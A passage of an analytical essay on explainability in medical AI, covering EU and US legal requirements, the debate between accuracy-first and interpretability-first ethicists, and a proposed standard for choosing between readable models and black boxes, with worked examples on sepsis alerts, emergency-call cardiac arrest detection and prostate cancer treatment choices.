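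Until HTI-5 takes effect, the American developer would also have to supply a model card if the alert came with certified records software. American patients have no general federal right to an explanation of the alert. Patients in the EU could ask the hospital for one under Article 86 if the hospital used the program for emergency triage, or under the GDPR if the alert effectively decided their treatment.

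A product that showed a nurse only "sepsis risk: 34 per cent" would therefore probably be lawful in both places, provided the company had shown that it worked and had given staff adequate instructions.

### Whether only Shapley values comply

Malinverno and colleagues suggest that Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP calculates, "could be the sole approach" that meets legal requirements, because the values rest on axioms of fair division. They wrote this in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act and before the Court of Justice ruled on the logic involved.

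The suggestion that only Shapley values comply is based on a mathematical result, not a legal one. None of the rules above adopts the conditions in Lundberg and Lee's proof or requires anyone to divide credit among features. The Court of Justice also said that a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, could be sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion.

A SHAP chart can even mislead a person about what the court thought they might need to know. The chart for the 72-year-old woman gave her low oxygen saturation a bar of +17 points, so she might reasonably conclude that normal saturation would have lowered her risk from 38 per cent to 21 per cent. With a saturation of 95 per cent, the network actually estimated her risk at 9 per cent, a fall of 29 points, because her age added much less to the risk once her oxygen was normal.

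The theorem also lets the company choose whom to compare the patient with. The woman's chart started from an average risk of 12 per cent, so the bars had to add up to 26 points. If the software compared her only with patients of about her own age, whose average might be 20 per cent, the bars would add up to 18, and age would account for little or none of that. Both charts could satisfy the axioms yet give her different reasons for the same estimate.

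SHAP could help a company meet some requirements, such as the FDA's recommendation to show how the logic applied to the patient. An additive model could do the same by listing its own terms. Either way, the company would still have to describe its data and test results, which Shapley values don't include.

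## A realistic standard for AI explanations in medicine

The law generally lets a hospital use a black box that its maker has tested and documented, but it gives no guidance on when a readable model would be the better choice. Ethicists disagree about that. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They describe one camp that follows the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy before explanation, and another that follows Luciano Floridi, who proposed adding explicability to the four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

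### Accuracy first

London (2019) starts from treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although how it works is still uncertain. London would judge AI as medicine judges these drugs, by whether it works in rigorous tests. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his conclusion that a "blanket preference for simpler models" is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients offset the risks. This condition would allow a less accurate but interpretable model if someone has shown that patients do better with it.

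The comparison with drugs is imperfect because, as Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity*, a drug's effect usually carries over from a trial to ordinary practice better than a model's accuracy does. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor.

Another objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows her own reasons, and can withhold it from a patient whose age group was barely represented in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can do the same with a black box by comparing her patient with the people in the training data. This works for age or ethnicity if the developer publishes the figures. The comparison would not have helped in Thailand, because a table of patients' ages doesn't include lighting conditions.

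### What clinicians do with the output

Hatherley and colleagues argue that London assumes too direct a link between a model's accuracy and patients' health. A prediction helps a patient only if a clinician responds to it well, and people often reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well, particularly if they find it opaque. Clinicians also want different things from a model. In a study by Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted the most accurate model possible, while others wanted one that pointed out suspicious areas for them to judge. One pathologist in the second group said that such a model "doesn't have to be very accurate". A less accurate model that clinicians use well could therefore help patients more than a more accurate one that they ignore.

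This is possible, but Hatherley and colleagues give no example of a less accurate readable model that led to better health. They add that even if clinicians' preference for readable models is a prejudice, designers may have to accommodate it to get their systems adopted. Training clinicians might be a smaller sacrifice than giving up accuracy. Readability also doesn't guarantee that people will follow good advice, since participants in the apartment experiments followed the readable model's good predictions no more closely than the black box's.

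Grote defends readable models because he thinks they are the most promising way to get models that keep working in new hospitals and that clinicians can work with. But he doubts that decision trees or regressions can replace the best deep networks, and he is more hopeful about networks with some readable parts.

Grote's main example is a network by Barnett and colleagues that compares the edges of a breast lesion with examples it has learned. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote calls that close, although the gap is larger than the 0.05 between AsymMirai and Mirai at five years. He also notes that it is unclear how the model compares with an unconstrained network, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, it lost by being readable. He accepts that the choice may come down to values, and prefers a model that works steadily everywhere to one that excels in some places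 and fails badly in others.

### Scarce resources and checks on the output

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues agree with London about most diagnosis. For a network that detects more than 15 kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, they think accuracy matters more than understanding how it works. They oppose making post hoc explanations a condition of approval, because these can make doctors wrongly believe they understand the model. Instead, they want regulators to require more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices.

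They make an exception when a model helps decide who gets a scarce resource. Their example is a system that predicts kidney damage to determine which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. Here they would use a readable model from the outset, even a less accurate one, to make the procedure fair.

The exception makes sense because patients' interests conflict. Everyone with a heart problem benefits from a more accurate diagnosis, but giving a dialysis machine to one patient means denying it to another, who can reasonably ask for the rule and challenge it. Accuracy still matters, because with a worse prediction, a machine can go to someone who needs it less. A readable rule can still be unfair, but the people it affects can see what they are objecting to.

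In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose largely giving up on explaining black boxes to their users. The paper has nearly 50 authors, including Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the "false hope" critique. It proposes that qualified experts instead check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about its inner workings. Its criticism explicitly excludes models that are readable by design, so it gives no reason to think such models are futile.

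A prediction is easiest to verify when the outcome is known soon. A biopsy can confirm within days that a lump is cancer, but nobody can check a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer on the day of her mammogram. Experts can only check how accurate the model was for earlier patients, which is much the same as validating it.

### What clinicians and patients ask for

In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians were less interested in technical transparency than in practical guidance on whether an output was relevant to their patient and how to fit it into their work. The experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a system's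 errors. Eight clinicians in one country cannot represent the profession, but their answers suggest that a SHAP chart may not address their main concern.

Patients and physicians may want different kinds of explanation. The news article *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged several kinds of explanation in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what produces a result and how, but the patient group reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ("what if") explanations.

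Neither a readable model nor a post hoc method can by itself explain what causes an illness, so a doctor would have to add the medical reasoning.

The public seems to prefer accuracy to explanation in medicine when asked to choose between them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries, which are groups of members of the public who deliberate on a question. Participants were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings. These are stated preferences, and people may be satisfied with explanations that don't improve decisions.

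### The proposed standard

None of these authors proposes the following standard, which is a synthesis of their positions:

1. Developers test every system, readable or not, on patients from hospitals new to it, and then with the clinicians who will use it. If its errors could cause serious harm, they run a randomised trial that measures patients' health.
2. They also build the best readable model they can from the same data, with similar effort, and publish the gap between the two models as a number of patients.
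3. The hospital uses the readable model if the gap is negligible or if the decision allocates something scarce.
4. Otherwise, it uses the black box, states the uncertainty of each output and monitors the results. It shows explanations only if tests have found that they improve decisions.

The first step comes from London and from Babic and colleagues. The second is close to Rudin's rule that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without first showing that no readable model can match it. Building a readable model for patient records usually takes little work, and the model has a fair chance of doing well because noisy medical data often have a large Rashomon set. Images can take much more work, and for open clinical questions no adequate readable model may exist. If none does, the developers should say so and go on to the fourth step.

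The hospital should decide what counts as negligible before it sees the results, and express it in terms of harm. Missing one more patient in 1,000 might be acceptable for a model that schedules check-ups but unacceptable for one that detects sepsis.

The format of an explanation needs testing as well as its content. *Medizinische Diagnosen* (2026), an LMU München press release on what appears to be the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that step-by-step reasoning was the best format and that radiologists who received it scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI.

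*Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine* (Raghupathi, 2026) proposes a different standard, in which the amount of explanation depends on the stakes. Systems that diagnose disease or recommend treatment would need comprehensive explanations, sepsis alerts would need lighter ones, and scheduling software would need only performance checks. In an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, a system should not delay treatment with an explanation.

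The rule about emergencies is sensible. But requiring comprehensive explanations when the stakes are high relies most heavily on current methods where their failures do the most harm. Raghupathi himself writes that these methods struggle to turn technical details into clinical meaning, and cites evidence that explanations can lead clinicians to accept flawed advice. The higher the stakes, the stronger the evidence should be that an explanation works before anyone requires it.

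### How many errors a readable model would have to help clinicians catch

London disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues partly about numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 patients are ill. A black box misses 30 of them and a readable model misses 40, with equal numbers of false alarms. If each model were used alone, ten more patients would miss a timely diagnosis with the readable model.

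Clinicians will catch some of the errors. If they catch three of the black box's 30 misses, or 10 per cent, 27 remain. For the readable model to do as well, they must catch 13 of its 40 misses, or 32.5 per cent. In general, if clinicians catch a share b of the black box's misses and a share r of the readable model's, the two models leave the same number of misses when 40(1 − r) = 30(1 − b).

| Share of the black box's misses caught | Patients still missed | Share of the readable model's misses that clinicians must catch |
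|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 25% |
| 10% | 27 | 32.5% |
| 20% | 24 | 40% |
| 50% | 15 | 62.5% |

Readability would therefore have to more than triple the rate at which clinicians catch the model's misses, from 10 to 32.5 per cent. No clinical experiment described so far has shown an effect that large for any kind of explanation. If the gap were smaller and the readable model missed 32 patients, clinicians would need to catch only five of them, or about 16 per cent, to make up the difference.

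Clinicians would also struggle in practice to catch a model's missed cases by reading its explanations, because many systems display nothing unless they raise an alarm. Clinicians would have to read the explanations for patients the model classified as healthy, and few would have the time.

Hatherley and colleagues could reply that the calculation leaves out correct alarms that clinicians ignore. The black box correctly flags 170 patients and the readable model 160. Suppose clinicians dismiss 10 per cent of the black box's correct alarms (17 patients) because they don't trust it, but only 5 per cent of the readable model's (8 patients). If they catch 10 per cent of each model's misses, the black box leaves 27 + 17 = 44 patients without a diagnosis, and the readable model leaves 36 + 8 = 44. The readable model would then do as well as the black box even though clinicians are no better at catching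 its misses.

The choice between models can therefore depend more on how often clinicians dismiss correct alarms than on the models' difference in accuracy. A hospital can measure both by having clinicians use each model on the same past cases.

The gap is also uncertain. Suppose both models miss 20 of the 200 patients, the black box alone misses another 10, and the readable model alone misses another 20. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 21 patients. The difference is not statistically significant, but a hospital could not conclude from these data that it is negligible. The hospital would need to test more patients or accept that the readable model might miss twice as many extra patients as it did in the test.

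### What each reader is owed

Clinicians need to know what an output means, how often it is right for patients like theirs, when to ignore it and what to do next. A warning that the patient differs from those in the training data may be more useful than a heat map. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds. A doctor could test a suspicion this way, for example by removing a previous diagnosis from the record. Clinicians should also have an explanation if testing shows that it helps them reject bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

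Patients are owed an honest account of the model's role, its reliability and the alternatives. Grote thinks that interpreting charts would burden them too much, and that consent forms or a doctor should convey how the model performs. VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh nhưng không thay thế* (2026), which appears to describe the skin experiments by Xu and colleagues, reports that the lay people who depended most on the AI were generally those who did worst without it. A fluent explanation could therefore mislead the patients who are least able to question it.

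A patient who wants a counterfactual should get one that someone has checked by running the model, along with a warning about what it means. For example, the model's estimate of 9 per cent for the 72-year-old woman at normal saturation does not mean that giving her oxygen would lower her risk to 9 per cent, because she would still have the illness that reduced her saturation. When a model allocates something scarce, patients should also get the rule itself and a way to appeal.

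Auditors need enough access to find problems that the developer missed or would prefer not to report. That includes test results by patient group, the readable model and the size of the gap, a record of updates and errors, and permission to run the system on altered inputs, such as a switched asthma entry or a mirrored mammogram.

Developers need access to everything, including the training data and the model's internal activity. Post hoc methods are least risky when developers use them, because developers can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it before any patient depends on it. Babic and colleagues, who are wary of such explanations in patient care, accept this use.

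### An emergency alert

*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines a system that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of survival, and dispatchers recognise only about 75 per cent of cases. In a study of past calls, the system detected more cases than dispatchers did and detected them faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't, because they rarely acted adequately on the alerts.

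The system would fail the first step of the standard, despite its accuracy. It achieved little because people did not act on it, which supports half of Hatherley and colleagues' argument. Nobody tested whether a readable model would have done better, so the case does not support the other half.

Amann and colleagues suspect a lack of trust, and mention both the missing explanations and the many false alarms. False alarms alone could explain much of the distrust, because fewer than 1 per cent of calls concern a cardiac arrest. As an example with invented detection and false-alarm rates, suppose 100 of 10,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest and the system detects 85 of them. If it also raises an alarm on 2 per cent of the other 9,900 calls, that adds 198 false alarms, and only 85 of its 283 alerts, or 30 per cent, are correct. A dispatcher who finds that seven in ten alerts are false may stop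 paying attention to them.

Amann and colleagues argue that without an explanation, dispatchers can only obey the system or ignore it, so it does not really support their decision. They suggest highlighting the words that triggered the alert. But the protocol also lets dispatchers ask the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The caller's answer is better evidence than the highlighted words, and getting it may take little longer than reading them.

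Under the standard, the developers would first build a readable model for comparison, perhaps a score that adds points for phrases such as "not breathing". If the readable model missed many more cases, the black box would be the better choice. Dispatchers would learn in training that about three alerts in ten are real and that a false alarm leads to one extra question. The system should also withhold its prediction for dialects it handles poorly, as Amann and colleagues recommend. It would highlight words only if doing so helped dispatchers start chest compressions sooner in simulated calls.

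### A treatment choice

The standard is harder to apply to treatment choices because they may have no single right answer. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* (2026), written by a physician, describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer and the same options. Surgery or radiation can cause incontinence. The usual alternative is to monitor the tumour and treat it if it progresses.

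Suppose a model predicts these outcomes for both men over ten years (the figures are invented):

| Outcome | Treat now | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Death from the cancer | 2% | 3% |
| Lasting incontinence | 15% | 2% |

Two men with identical predictions should choose differently if they disagree enough about how bad incontinence is compared with death. If one considers it a twentieth as bad, treating now has a total harm of 2 + 15/20 = 2.75 and monitoring has 3 + 2/20 = 3.1, so he should choose treatment. If the other considers it a fifth as bad, the totals are 2 + 15/5 = 5 and 3 + 2/5 = 3.4, so he should choose monitoring.

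A system that only recommended surgery would not show how it had weighed the two harms, and no accuracy test could show that its weights were right for a particular patient. For treatment choices, the standard should therefore also require that the step that weighs the outcomes against each other be readable, and that the patient be able to change the weights. A black box may still predict the outcomes of each option, so this requirement does not reduce predictive accuracy.

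The predictions also need better evidence than a diagnosis does. Hospital records show what happened to each man under the treatment he received, not what would have happened under the other one. If surgeons mostly operated on healthier men, surgery would look safer than it is. Developers would need data from randomised trials, or very careful adjustment for such differences, before they could meaningfully measure the gap between a readable model and a black box.

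### When the test data share the model's fault

The same problem leads to the most serious objection to the standard as a whole: a fault in the data may account for part of the measured accuracy gap between the black box and the readable model. The asthma pattern probably raised scores on the pneumonia records, and external validation might not have exposed it, because other hospitals also treated asthmatics intensively. If clinicians had corrected the readable model and nobody had corrected the black box, the black box's dangerous rule would have counted as extra accuracy under the standard.

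Building the readable model is a partial answer, because clinicians can read it before anyone compares the scores, list the patterns that look wrong, and then test the black box for the same patterns by changing its inputs. They should compare the two models only after correcting both. A randomised trial would add protection because it measures what happens to patients once doctors act on the predictions.

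Neither would reliably catch a fault that only the black box had learned and that affected few patients. Suppose 50 of a trial's 5,000 participants are pregnant, and the fault raises pregnant patients' risk of death from 4 to 12 per cent. With 25 pregnant patients in each group, researchers would expect one death without the black box and three with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A hospital might therefore reasonably insist on a larger gap before it chooses a black box for decisions where a hidden fault could kill. How much larger is a matter of judgement, because nobody can estimate how common undiscovered faults are.
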